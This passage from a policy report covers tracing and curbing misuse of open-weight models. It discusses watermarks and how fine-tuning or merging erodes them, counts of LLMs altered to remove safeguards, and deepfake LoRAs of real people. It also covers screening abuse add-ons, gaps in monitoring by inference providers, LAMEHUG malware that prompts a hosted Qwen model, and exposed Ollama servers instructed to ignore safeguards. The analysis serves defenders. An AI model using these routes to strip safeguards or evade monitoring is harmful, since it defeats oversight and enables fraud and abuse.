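where ξ is the noise, σ its standard deviation, and g the list of desired changes (the gradient). For any text written without knowledge of the key, ψ follows a standard normal distribution, so the developer can set the false-positive rate exactly.

Adding more noise makes the mark easier to detect but damages the model's writing. MarkTune starts with a little noise, then trains the model further, rewarding it for text with a high ψ while keeping its writing close to good human writing or to a stronger model's. Zhao and colleagues tested both methods on 200-token passages from two models and in two kinds of writing. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, MarkTune detected 93 to 98 percent of the passages, compared with 62 to 79 percent for GaussMark. MarkTune detected about 84 percent of news-style passages after light paraphrasing, but only about a quarter after heavier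 paraphrasing.

A third method, *OpenStamp*, changes only the last layer of the model, which turns its internal state into word probabilities. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026) prepared a fixed set of green lists and altered this layer to favour similar lists for passages with similar meanings. They aimed to preserve the pattern when someone rewords the text. The detector measures how much more likely the text is under the marked model than under the unmarked one, averaged over all the words. In most tests, it caught nearly all marked passages with a false positive rate of 0.1 percent.

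Comparing two models uses more information than counting green words, but it makes errors harder to predict. Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge that typical scores for unmarked text vary with its source, so no single false-positive rate applies to every author and other AI model. The developer must also keep the unmarked weights private, because anyone with both versions could work out the difference. OpenStamp therefore can't protect a model whose original weights are already public.

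### How well watermarks survive further training

People who download a model often modify it for ordinary reasons, with no thought of hiding anything. Gloaguen and colleagues tested five watermarks on a Llama 2 model with seven billion parameters. Most remained detectable after compression, which is designed to leave the model's behaviour nearly unchanged. Further training on general web text did far more damage, and later studies found similar losses:

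| Study | Watermark | False-positive rate | Detected before | Further training | Detected after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues | Five methods | 5% | 81–99% | 500 steps on web text, changing all weights | 9–48% |
| Scharff and colleagues | Distilled green lists | 1% | About 98% | Fine-tuning on one subject or language | 15–25% in that subject or language, 28–40% elsewhere |
| Bakshi and colleagues | OpenStamp | 1% | 99.8% on news text | Training to follow instructions | 100% on news text, 70% on answers to instructions |
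| Shekhar and colleagues | OpenStamp, two models | At most 1% for text from the unmarked model | 95% and 85% | 500 steps on web text, with a small add-on | 29% and 12% |

A detection rate of 9 percent with 5 percent false positives is barely better than guessing. The table also shows that a watermark can stay detectable in one kind of writing while weakening in another. Fine-tuning a model to write scam messages may weaken the watermark most in those messages, and a developer testing it on news articles would still think it was working.

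The two sets of results for OpenStamp are less contradictory than they look. *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification* (Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard, 2026) scored passages of only 64 tokens, compared with 200 in the tests by Bakshi and colleagues. It flagged a passage only if the marked model made it at least 100 times as likely as the unmarked model did. After further training, a randomly chosen marked passage still outscored a randomly chosen unmarked one 97.5 percent of the time for one model and 93 percent for the other. Much of the signal remained but was too weak to cross the threshold. Longer passages or a lower threshold would probably recover some of the lost detections, though a lower threshold would also cause more false alarms.

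Shekhar and colleagues' detector flagged none of the 500 unmarked passages they tested for each model, but a sample of that size can't rule out a true false positive rate of about 0.8 percent. The passages also came from the unmarked version of the same model, so the result doesn't establish how often the detector would flag human writing. The researchers also derived a mathematical upper limit on the share of marked texts that the detector would miss. That limit was 100 percent for every version they tested, so it doesn't guarantee that the detector would catch any marked text.

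Merging models causes similar trouble. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, count more than 40,000 merged models on Hugging Face. They tried to prepare a watermark for merging by simulating it during training. At each step they temporarily blended the marked model with the unmarked original in random proportions,

blended weights = α × marked weights + (1 − α) × original weights

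and trained the marked model so that the blend would still carry the watermark. With one common merging method, detection rose by 25 percentage points on average and by as much as 51. The watermark also held up better under merging methods that the training had not simulated.

Training a watermark into a model for longer also helps it survive later training. Gloaguen and colleagues trained a watermark into a small GPT-2 model using about nine billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of further training on web text, the detector caught 57 to 63 percent of passages at a 1 percent false-positive rate, compared with 47 percent for the standard version. Repeating this for a large model would be expensive and still leave many passages undetected.

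People can also remove watermarks on purpose, and a careful criminal could choose a model that never had one. Watermarks on open models are therefore most useful for studying how widely people use lightly modified copies, and for catching those who don't know or don't care that a mark is there. The absence of a watermark is almost no evidence that a person wrote the text.

Tracing images is similarly uncertain. Mai and colleagues report conflicting research on whether watermarks in image generators survive fine-tuning. If someone combines a general model with an add-on file that supplies a victim's likeness, a watermark in the general model could at best identify that model, not the add-on.

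### From a model to a person

Explosives makers can mark their products in a comparable way by mixing in identification taggants, tiny coded particles that may survive a blast and let investigators identify the maker and batch. Switzerland has required them since 1980. In 1998, a committee of the US National Research Council recommended against requiring them in the United States at that time. Its caution is relevant to watermarks because a bomber can mix an untagged explosive at home, much as a fraudster can choose an unmarked model.

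A taggant, the coded marker added to an explosive, identifies only the batch, even when it is perfectly preserved. Investigators then have to trace the batch through the records of manufacturers and dealers to a list of buyers. Changing the code regularly keeps that list short. Every copy of a published model carries the same mark, as if all the copies came from a single enormous batch, so the mark can't narrow down who used the model.

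A developer could narrow down the source of a leak by giving each early recipient a copy with a different watermark. Zhao and colleagues found that texts made with one MarkTune key rarely matched another key, with error rates close to the intended level. With 50 testers, this might reveal whose copy had leaked. With 1,000 recipients and a 1 percent false-positive rate for each key, a single unrelated text would match about ten people, so the developer would need a far stricter threshold and probably much longer texts. The developer would also have to pay to prepare and test every copy. Even a correct match would identify only the copy's original recipient, who may not have misused it, since someone else could have stolen it.

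Once the weights are public, separate copies no longer help. Tse and colleagues accept that developers then can't trace particular cases of misuse to a source. A watermark on a scam message may show that it came from a certain model, but it can't show who ran the model, who wrote the prompt or who sent the message. It also doesn't show that the developer was at fault, since anyone with the model can produce harmful text that carries its watermark.

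Tracing can still support other evidence. Mai and colleagues give the example of police who find a watermarked abusive image on a seized device. The watermark identifies the model that produced the image and, with other clues, may help the police decide whether the device's owner created the image or downloaded it. The police in this example already have a suspect. To find one, they would normally need account details, payment records or server logs from a company that dealt with the user.

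## Monitoring the platforms that host models

Investigators can often find out from the hosting platform who published a model. People upload files to Hugging Face or Civitai (a site for image generators and their add-on files) through accounts. The platform receives each file before the public does, so its staff can read what the uploader wrote, examine the file and refuse to publish it.

### What a platform can see

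Much of the information that platforms hold about a model is public. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of two million models, describes the record that Hugging Face supplies for each one. The record includes the uploader's name, the creation date, counts of downloads and likes, the kind of task the model performs, and tags, which can include the name of the parent model. On Civitai, uploaders add sample images and searchable labels such as "Celebrity", which suggest what they expect other users to want. Platforms also have account details that outsiders can't see.

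*The ATOM Report* (2026) uses the parent tag to measure how widely people build on popular language models. It leaves out derivatives with five or fewer downloads and copies that people re-upload in formats for home use. These exclusions make sense for measuring ordinary adoption, but someone looking for misuse would want to include the home-use copies.

A platform can combine its records into a monitoring programme with six steps:

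| Step | What staff do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Look for telltale words in names, tags and descriptions, in several languages | Uploaders can use neutral words |
| Follow ancestry | Check the declared parents and descendants of each suspicious model | Uploaders can name the wrong parent or none |
| Test | Send harmful requests to a language model, or measure an image model's internal activity | Tests cost computing time, and some would break the law |
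| Review | Weigh the description, test results and account history | The work is slow and often distressing |
| Remove | Withdraw the file, tell the uploader why and keep a record | Downloaded copies still work |
| Block re-uploads | Compare new files with removed ones | A compressed or altered copy no longer matches exactly |

### Language models advertised as having no safeguards

In *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from late 2025, Casper said that searching Hugging Face for either of two common labels would turn up about 7,000 models that people had deliberately altered to remove their safeguards.

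*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) gives the latest detailed count. 10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and collected everything published by 15 prolific accounts. This produced 17,727 candidates dating from January 2024 to early March 2026. 10a Labs then used OpenAI's GPT-5 to sort the candidates and remove false hits, which made up about 30 percent. Of the remaining 12,360, 3,471 were original models without safeguards and 8,164 were compressed copies of such models. The rest were merged models and harmful training datasets.

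| Source | Period | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casper | Late 2025 | Search for two labels | About 7,000 models |
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | To March 2025 | Software that learned from a small set of known examples | 11,598 models |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | 55 search terms, 15 accounts and an AI classifier | 3,471 originals and 8,164 compressed copies |

These counts used different methods, so they don't form a trend. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) examined more than 700,000 language models and found more without safeguards than Casper's search did, even though the paper's data ended months earlier. The 10a Labs figure of 3,471 is the best guide to how many different models exist, while 12,360 is closer to the number of pages a platform's staff would have to review.

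Changes within a single study are more informative. People published about 89 original models a month until November 2025, when a new automated tool made the work easier. After that, they published about 338 a month. The 10a Labs researchers did not check GPT-5's sorting against human judgement, so the error rate is unknown. Their search would also have missed models with neutral descriptions.

Models advertised as having no safeguards don't always comply with harmful requests. 10a Labs cites a 2025 survey by Sokhansanj in which such models complied with 74.1 percent of unsafe requests. A platform could send the same requests to the parent model to see how much the alteration changed compliance.

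Removing an original model often leaves its copies online. The originals had an average of 2.4 compressed copies each, but about 1,800 of those copies came from one producer's 192 models. The other originals averaged about two, so removal may work better on less popular models.

Three accounts published 52 percent of the compressed copies, but closing one of them would mostly remove ordinary models. That account hosts more than 26,000 models, and 10a Labs counted only 364 of them as copies of models without safeguards. A platform could instead require such accounts to check new uploads against a list of removed models. Another of the three accounts, with 936 copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers collected their data. They state that its models survive as copies elsewhere but don't give a follow-up count.

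Model pages contain little information about how the models are used, so 10a Labs also searched GitHub for software built on them. It found 1,643 applications and classified 411 (25 percent) as explicitly malicious, such as those designed for fraud or writing malware. The rest could be used lawfully or harmfully. The number of new applications began rising in mid-2025, months before the surge in new models. This rise coincided with the growth of Ollama, a service that makes models easy to download and run at home. Platforms may therefore reduce harmful use more by monitoring ready-to-run copies than by looking only for originals.

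### Image models made to depict real people

Image models are easier to study in one respect, because uploaders often name the person a model depicts. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, the Oxford researchers Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) collected the records of every Civitai model tagged "Celebrity" up to December 2024. They found 34,439 models with a total of 14.9 million downloads. Four-fifths were LoRA add-ons. Some models depicted film stars and musicians, and others people known mainly from social media, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

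The researchers also labelled 15,349 variants of two popular families of image models by hand, using their names and descriptions. More than 2,000 were made to depict an identifiable person, and 96 percent of these depicted women. Fewer than 200 were on Hugging Face, and the rest were on Civitai.

For ethical reasons, Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any images, so they could not determine how many of the models produced sexual ones. About 14.5 percent of the "Celebrity" models also had the tag "sexy". Uploaders had a reason to avoid such tags, because Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) supports the overall count: of 221,304 Civitai files surveyed, 33,804 were flagged as made to depict a real person. This support is limited because both studies relied on the platform's own labels.

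The "Celebrity" models came from 2,804 accounts. One account uploaded 975, while about half uploaded only one each. Reviewing the busiest accounts first would be efficient, but about 1,400 accounts with a single model would still remain to be checked.

Civitai's rules at the time applied mainly to what visitors saw on the site. A model could stay if its sample images were not sexual, even when its description hinted at sexual use. Hugging Face's written rules were stricter because they banned content published without the explicit consent of the people it represented. None of the model pages that Hawkins and colleagues examined mentioned consent.

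### Screening image models without making images

A platform can't always test a suspicious image model by running it, because trying to generate child sexual abuse material is illegal in the United States and several other countries, whatever the reason. *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that stops before the model produces an image.

The image generators they studied start with random noise and refine it over many steps. The researchers attached an add-on file to its base model, fed in m samples of noise and recorded the model's internal activity at each step. They then calculated a profile for the add-on,

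profile = (1/m) × (H₁ + H₂ + … + Hₘ)

where each H is the average internal activity for one noise sample. A classifier learned to distinguish the profiles of add-ons made for abuse material from those of ordinary and adult ones.

Authorised organisations gave the researchers access to 18 abuse add-ons for one base model, 34 for another and 74 for a third. The classifier identified all of them. It wrongly flagged under 1 percent of ordinary add-ons for two of the base models and 4.2 percent for the other.

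These are promising results from small samples. A classifier that detects only 85 percent of abuse add-ons would still have about a 5 percent chance of finding all 18. As with watermarks, false alarms could also outnumber correct ones on a large platform. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 new add-ons were made for abuse material, and the screen found them all but wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others. Staff would have 1,099 files to review, 999 of them false alarms. They could use the screen to decide which files to review first, but a flag wouldn't justify automatic removal or an accusation against an uploader.

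Suriyakumar and colleagues disguised files without changing what the files did. A simpler classifier that used the raw weights then performed worse, but their own method still performed well. Their method can only detect files trained directly on abusive material, so it may miss an abusive capability that someone creates by combining harmless-looking files.

*Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026) describes an approach that takes less computation because it examines the add-on's weights without running the base model. The researchers trained a classifier to judge age using lawful add-ons that depict faces, then applied it to unrelated content. A platform would need a classifier that gives no age result for such files, because most uploads have nothing to do with a person's age.

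### How Civitai changed its rules

Civitai did not always discourage models of real people. In 2023 it let users offer rewards, called bounties, for new models, and at least one was for a model of a private person with no significant public presence online, according to 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces 'Bounties' for Deepfakes of Real People*. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reports that when an artist complained about a model that imitated their style, Civitai staff replied that they would leave such models online and hold a contest to encourage more.

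Civitai later displayed a notice on some bounties for real people. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026) reports that the notice allowed only non-sexual images and non-commercial use, and included instructions for the person depicted to request removal. Civitai was stricter about child abuse material. Hawkins and colleagues report that the company said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for such material and removed five to ten models a month.

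Payment companies caused the larger changes in 2025. Under pressure from them, Civitai stopped users earning money from depictions of real people and made such content harder to find (404 Media, *Civitai Is Banning AI-Generated Incest and Diapers*). The site then lost its card processor and had to suspend card payments from 23 May (announcement covered in 404 Media, *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*). That month, Civitai banned models of real people, citing both payment companies and new legislation, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*.

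A payment company can threaten all of a site's card income over a small part of its content, so it can force a change faster than a court can. It can also push lawful material off a site. Tensor.Art, a similar platform, restricted pornographic models in general as well as models of celebrities, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. A site that doesn't depend on card payments has less reason to comply.

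Civitai gave uploaders a short period before removing their models. Users had already begun organising an archive, and they re-uploaded more than 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about 15 percent of the number that *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* counted on Civitai. A platform could partly avoid this problem by stopping public downloads immediately while still letting uploaders retrieve their own files.

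Hugging Face still had a problem with sexual deepfakes a year later. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes tests by AI Forensics, a European watchdog. Seven of nine leading image tools on the site would digitally undress a woman when plainly asked, and only 3 percent of tools had any moderation. Nine is a small sample, but a platform could run the same kind of test on many more tools, using pictures of adults who had consented.

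### Proving what a model was made for

New laws cover some of these models directly, while others cover only the images. Mai and colleagues compare the laws of England and Wales with those of the United States:

| Law | What it covers | What a case may depend on |
|---|---|---|
| UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 | Generators of child sexual abuse images, and generators of intimate images of adults without their consent | What the generator's maker intended |
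| US TAKE IT DOWN Act 2025 | Publishing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones | Whether the image shows an identifiable person who did not consent |
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act 2025 | Developing or distributing AI systems for making abusive images | Whether that was the sole intent |
| Minnesota bill HF 1606 | Services that let users "nudify" an identifiable person | What the service does and how much skill the user needs |

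The TAKE IT DOWN Act also requires platforms to act on a valid removal request within 48 hours and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. This rule works best for pictures. It is unclear whether a model's weights could legally count as an image, since a model can generate any number of new pictures without containing a recoverable copy of any of them. A woman could therefore have a sample image removed from a model's page within two days while the model remained available.

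She may also struggle to prove that the model depicts her. Staff could check by generating images, but this might create new abusive pictures of her. Researchers haven't yet developed a reliable way to compare a photograph with a model's weights. In many cases a platform could decide from the model's name, description and sample images, which often identify the person openly.

The UK offences concern a generator's purpose, so a general image model isn't illegal just because someone could abuse it. This protects ordinary developers but makes guilt harder to prove. Mai and colleagues found no prosecutions in either country under laws against generators. They expect prosecutors to rely on where a model circulated, how people advertised it, and any prompts or file names on a seized device. Cases will be harder when a person has combined a general image editor with an add-on that reproduces someone's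 face, because neither file is an abuse generator by itself.

Platforms hold much of the evidence of a model's purpose and may destroy it when they delete the model's page. They should preserve the description, upload time and account details, even where the law prevents them from keeping the file. US platforms must report child sexual abuse material to the national hotline when they become aware of it.

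### How Reuters bought fentanyl ingredients online

Websites that carry advertisements for chemicals face a similar problem, because a seller can return under another name after losing a listing. In an investigation published in July 2024, Reuters tested how easily a stranger could buy the ingredients of fentanyl. Its reporters found sellers online and spent about $3,600, mostly in bitcoin, on 12 chemicals that can serve as precursors, along with other supplies and basic equipment. A few sellers cheated them, but most of the goods arrived as ordinary parcels. Reuters estimated that the main ingredients could have produced at least three million tablets.

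A test purchase measures availability better than a count of advertisements. Some advertisements are scams, and when one disappears, the seller may just have moved to another site. Online marketplaces in the European Union must detect and report suspicious sales of explosives precursors, but even a full set of reports wouldn't show how easily a determined buyer could get the chemicals.

Platforms could run a similar test on removed models. An employee with a new account could spend half an hour looking for each one, first on the same platform and then through ordinary web searches. Sellers of chemicals and people who publish models for strangers both have to be easy to find, which also makes them easier to monitor. If the employee could get a removed model only through a private invitation, the removal would at least have kept it from casual users.

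### Whether removal reduces use or moves it

In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) studied two events in the spring of 2025. The US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April, and a week later MrDeepfakes, a large site for sexual deepfakes, shut down after a service provider dropped it.

The researchers looked for changes in the deepfake sections of three other forums. To estimate activity without the two events, they combined data from other pornographic sections of each forum in a mix that matched the deepfake section's earlier activity. They then measured the gap between actual and estimated activity through September 2025.

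Activity increased on all three forums. One had 737 more posts a week than expected and 111 more newly active contributors. On another, the section for AI-generated images had 103 more posts a week, although the sections for fakes and celebrities did not change significantly. The third, a request board on 4chan, had about 3,300 more posts a week. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts there, 86 percent were requests for sexual deepfakes, and most of the targets seemed to be private individuals.

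MrDeepfakes had about seven years of posts, 48,734 in total, or roughly 130 a week, so people moving from that site are unlikely to explain all of the 737 extra posts on a single forum. Some of the growth probably came from new interest or from other sites. The increase on that forum also began in March, before either event. 4chan had been offline for 11 days in April, and the statistical test was weak because the site had few sections to compare. Civitai also banned models of real people during the study.

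The study gives good evidence that activity continued after a major site closed, but weaker evidence that the closure caused the increases. It also can't show what effect the 48-hour rule had, because platforms had until May 2026 to comply. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found no sign that the three forums were removing deepfakes, so they measured people's response to a new law rather than to its enforcement.

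Counting posts also misses people who stop sharing images but continue to make them. Open Measures' *4chan Users Are Sharing Tools and Tips for Homebrewing AI Deepfake Porn* reports that some users are learning to make the images in private as the legal risks of sharing grow. Victims may suffer less public humiliation, but platforms will also see less of the abuse.

Download records could help show what happened to the models that Civitai banned. Civitai's "Celebrity" models had averaged about 570,000 downloads a month since the site's launch. In the Oxford sample, models of real people on Hugging Face had about 78,000 downloads a month before the ban. If the Hugging Face figure later rose by much less than 570,000, the ban probably reduced public downloads, unless other public sites made up the difference. The comparison would be rough because the two platforms count downloads differently,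 and it would not detect use of copies that people already had.

A stronger study would list the models before the platform removed them, then search for each one on other platforms at regular intervals, using the tracing methods described earlier to recognize renamed copies. Reports from victims would add evidence about private use. For language models without safeguards, a platform could remove the files in randomly chosen batches and compare what happened to each batch. It shouldn't use that design for models that generate sexual content of real people, because it would have to leave some of them online for the experiment.

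### Keeping modified models available for research

Some safety research depends on models that other people have altered. Independent researchers can use them to find out what an open model will do without its safeguards, even if they lack the money or skill to make the changes themselves. Suriyakumar and colleagues needed about 1,000 ordinary and adult add-ons from Civitai to test their screening method on realistic files. Counts in this field also depend on public records, which disappear when a platform deletes the pages.

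Defenders may also use altered language models in their daily work. Cybersecurity tools made up 16 percent of the applications that 10a Labs found, and some could help a company test its own systems. The 10a Labs researchers considered most of the applications ambiguous, so removing every language model without safeguards would affect many lawful users. It would also achieve little where copies are easy to find.

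Platforms could reasonably leave most of these language models online but remove those that their makers advertise for crime and those that add a serious new capability. They could also give vetted researchers access to removed models. A leak of a removed model would usually do less damage than a leak of an unreleased one, because the public has already had access to the removed model.

The case for public access is much weaker for image models that sexualise real people without consent, because each use can create another victim. Researchers can study many of these models through descriptions and download records, as the Oxford team did. Generators of child sexual abuse material should be available only to organisations with legal authority to examine them. In England and Wales, section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act lets the government authorise testing of these generators, but the scheme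 isn't yet operating. The United States has no equivalent, so screening methods developed there will have to rely mostly on tests that produce no images.

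## Monitoring the services and machines that run models

When a hosting platform removes a model, people who have already downloaded it can keep using it, but only if they have a computer that can run it. The largest open models need hardware that few people own, so most of their users rent machines or pay a company that runs the model. Both kinds of company have customer accounts, payment records and server logs. They can also cut off a customer who misuses a model, even after its weights are public.

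### How much memory the largest models need

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the memory of the chips that do the calculations. The weights alone take up

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Thinking Machines' Inkling has 975 billion weights, which take up 1,950 GB of memory at 16 bits each and about 488 GB at four bits. Inkling uses only 41 billion of its weights for each token, which reduces computing time but not memory, because the next token may use different weights.

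The chips also have to hold working data for each conversation, so the real requirement is higher. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) lists 600 GB or more for the four-bit version. A top-end home graphics card has about 32 GB, so Inkling would need at least 19 of them. A server with eight 80 GB data-centre chips has 640 GB, just above that minimum, though the company recommends newer Nvidia chips with more memory.

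| Model | Weights | Memory at about four bits per weight | Hardware that can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical small model | 8 billion | 4 GB plus working data | A good laptop |
| Inkling-Small | 276 billion | 180 GB | One Nvidia B300 chip or two H200s |
| Inkling | 975 billion | 600 GB | Four B300s or eight H200s |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,560 GB plus working data | More than eight H200s |

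Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026. They are a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison, 2026), and Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 chips, according to the cloud company Northflank (2026). Using someone else's copy is much easier. On the day of the release, Willison found seven companies offering K3 through OpenRouter, which passes requests to other providers. Most charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

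### Who can manage without renting

People can shrink a large model further if they accept worse answers. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026) describes a version of Inkling with some weights cut to about one bit. At roughly 270 GB, it is 86 percent smaller than the original and keeps about 74 percent of its accuracy on one measure. Some desktop computers also have unusually large memories. According to Willison, Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model with a trillion weights, can run on two Mac Studio computers that cost about $10,000 each. A criminal business could afford that, though it is expensive for a hobbyist, and governments and large companies own whole data centres.

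Much misuse, such as writing scam messages, needs only a model small enough to run on a home computer. Running a model locally bypasses rate limits, access controls and monitoring, as De Gregorio points out in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025).

Monitoring rented machines is therefore most useful when the first open model with some dangerous ability is very large. Until a smaller model has the same ability, people without much money or technical skill will have to get it from a company that can keep records. Nobody knows how long that period would last for a given ability, but better compression and cheaper memory will shorten it.

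### What providers can record

How much a company can see depends on what it sells:

| Service | What the company can record | What it normally can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Inference provider | Customer account, payment, model, times, requests and answers | The people using a business customer's application |
| Relay that passes requests to other providers | Its own customers, and requests as they pass through | How each provider handles the requests |
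| Cloud company that runs a model the customer has chosen | Customer account, the model's name, hours and volume of use, and requests if the contract allows | Changes the customer made to the model beforehand |
| Cloud company that rents out a whole machine | Customer account, payment, type of chip, hours and volume of network traffic | Which model is running, and the requests and answers |

When requests pass through a relay, each company may have only part of the evidence. The provider running the model receives thousands of requests from a single business customer, the relay, and may not know which came from the same person. The relay knows that but may not keep the requests. Either company could fix this by assigning each end customer a random code, so that the provider could report a suspicious code without learning the customer's name.

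A cloud company has less evidence of misuse when it rents out a whole machine, because its contracts and security systems normally keep its staff out of customers' data. Some chips also encrypt data while they process it, so the company can't read it. To the company, a long rental of eight powerful chips looks the same whether the customer is training a translation model or running a fraud.

Providers' terms of service typically ban illegal use and let the provider suspend accounts. These terms have a firmer legal basis than most model licences, because customers must agree to them to get the service. They also determine whether the provider may inspect requests, which staff may read those requests and for what purpose.

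Developers of open models mostly leave monitoring to providers and application companies. Thinking Machines recommends that both add filters, rate limits and monitoring to its open model Inkling, because the model sometimes complies with harmful requests framed as role-play. It can't require these measures, because it released Inkling under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

The size of a customer's bill is a poor clue to misuse. Suppose a scammer uses K3 to write 10,000 messages, each from 200 tokens of instructions and with 400 tokens of text. At the prices Willison found, the whole batch would cost

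10,000 × (200 × $3 + 400 × $15) ÷ 1,000,000 = $66

A law firm summarising its files could easily spend more in a morning than someone misusing a model. An inference provider therefore can't rely on quantity the way chemical suppliers do, and usually has to look at the requests themselves or at a pattern across many of them.

### What happens when a provider promises to keep nothing

Many business customers want a provider to delete their requests as soon as it has answered them, an arrangement known as zero data retention. Hospitals and law firms may be unable to use an outside service without it. Deleting the requests also protects customers if someone later breaks into the provider's systems.

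A provider can still do some monitoring under such a contract. Software can check each request while it is in memory, refuse the dangerous ones and record only that a check gave a warning. But if someone splits a harmful task into ten innocent-looking requests, the provider can't reconstruct the task from them. Staff also can't reread a flagged request to check whether the software was wrong, and police who investigate a month later will find an account name but no evidence of what the customer did.

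Providers could make a narrower promise to delete ordinary requests immediately and keep flagged ones for a few weeks, with access limited to a small team. Customers would need to know this before signing up, and providers would need to publish how often they flag requests, because a filter that flags a tenth of all traffic would make the promise nearly worthless. Even then, providers couldn't search deleted requests for kinds of misuse they hadn't known to look for.

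### Moonshot's condition for companies that host Kimi K3

Kimi K3's licence gives its developer, Moonshot AI, an unusual way to find out who is running the model. A company that sells access to language models, or fine-tuning of them, must make a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before any commercial use if the company and its affiliates had revenue above $20 million over any 12 consecutive months. The requirement doesn't apply to companies that use K3 only internally, build it into a specific feature of a product, or merely relay requests to another host.

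The threshold in Moonshot's licence is low enough to cover almost every cloud platform that resells models, according to the newsletter Interconnected. The licence includes a general requirement to obey the law, but no duty to look for misuse. Z.AI's licence for GLM-5.3 sets its threshold for hosts at $10 billion, which is 500 times higher, but it calls for a security review.

Moonshot's motive seems to be commercial. Outlook Business reports that the company has sought to share revenue with large American cloud companies, which are its main route to business customers. Customer terms for Kimi models at Databricks, a data company, ban using them to build competing AI systems. If Moonshot can pass on a rule that protects its business, it could use the same contracts to require hosts to screen customers, keep records for a set time and report serious misuse.

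That would resemble the registration of chemical wholesalers, except that a private company would hold the register and decide what to do with it. A host with revenue under $20 million could avoid any agreement, so a licence meant to prevent misuse would also need a condition that covers small hosts.

### How LAMEHUG used a hosted open model

In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported an attack on the country's security and defence sector. Government bodies had received emails that seemed to come from a ministry official, with malicious software attached. *APT28 Targets Security and Defence Sector with AI-Powered Software* (2025), published by CERT-UA's parent agency, SSSCIP, calls the program LAMEHUG. The program collected information about the infected computer, searched for documents and sent them to the attackers. CERT-UA linked the attack with moderate confidence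 to APT28, a hacking group controlled by Russian intelligence.

The LAMEHUG malware was unusual because it contained written descriptions of what it should do and used a language model to turn them into commands. According to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking methods, it sent these requests through Hugging Face's online service to a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. The service received the requests and the key identifying the account that made them, but Alibaba, which developed Qwen, would not have received the requests.

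The attackers took an unnecessary risk by doing this. At four bits per weight, that Qwen model needs about 16 GB of memory, so they could have run it on one good graphics card of their own. *The emerging use of malware invoking AI*, from the security company Wiz, notes that attackers could also have generated and tested the commands in advance, without using a model during the attack. Commands written during such attacks varied each time and sometimes failed, partly because the models refused. Wiz adds that the requests probably left a log that the AI services could investigate, and that the services could have stopped a longer campaign.

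CERT-UA did not report whether anyone examined those logs or closed the accounts. Unless a host had kept records, it could not tell an investigator when the first request arrived, how many infected machines sent one, or whether the same account had tested earlier versions.

Researchers have since used attackers' dependence on hosted models to find other malware. *LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*, by SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne, describes a year-long search of VirusTotal, a service where people submit suspicious files. The team looked for account keys issued by AI services and for instructions addressed to a model. They found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Most were harmless programs whose developers had left a key inside by mistake, according to Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*,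 but some led to real malware. A provider that receives such a key can disable it, which may stop the malware from working. The provider should be cautious about blaming the account's owner, since attackers may have stolen the key.

The organisation under attack may notice the requests too. Resilience Media stresses that LAMEHUG is stealthier because it generates its commands through a public service, whereas Splunk's *Analytics Story* calls such traffic abnormal in most company networks. Both could be right, since requests to Hugging Face would stand out in a ministry's accounts department but not at a software company.

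Malware that runs a model locally doesn't leave this trail. PromptLock, a ransomware prototype that security researchers discovered in August 2025, ran a small version of gpt-oss locally. It turned out to be an academic experiment by a team at New York University, but it showed that attackers don't need an outside service.

### Servers that strangers can use

Some people run a model on their own machine and leave it open to the internet, usually without a password. Ollama, a program for running models at home, accepts requests only from the computer it runs on unless the owner changes a setting. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* (January 2026), a joint study with the internet-scanning company Censys, looked for exposed machines running Ollama. It found 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries over 293 days of scans. Just over 30 percent were in China, according to The Hacker News (2026).

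The total overstates how many servers are available at once. More than a third of the hosts appeared in only one observation. Home internet addresses change, so some of these may be the same machine under different addresses. About 23,000 hosts, 13 percent of the total, accounted for 76 percent of the observations. These stable machines would be the most useful to someone looking for free computing power, and defenders should start with them.

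Most of the hosts ran small or medium-sized models, often with 8 to 14 billion weights, so people don't run Inkling or K3 on them. Nearly half advertised that their model could use software tools, which could let a stranger do more than generate text if the owner had connected the model to files or other programs. SentinelLABS found at least 201 hosts, about one in 870, with standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safeguards, but the researchers could read only the instructions that servers returned when queried.

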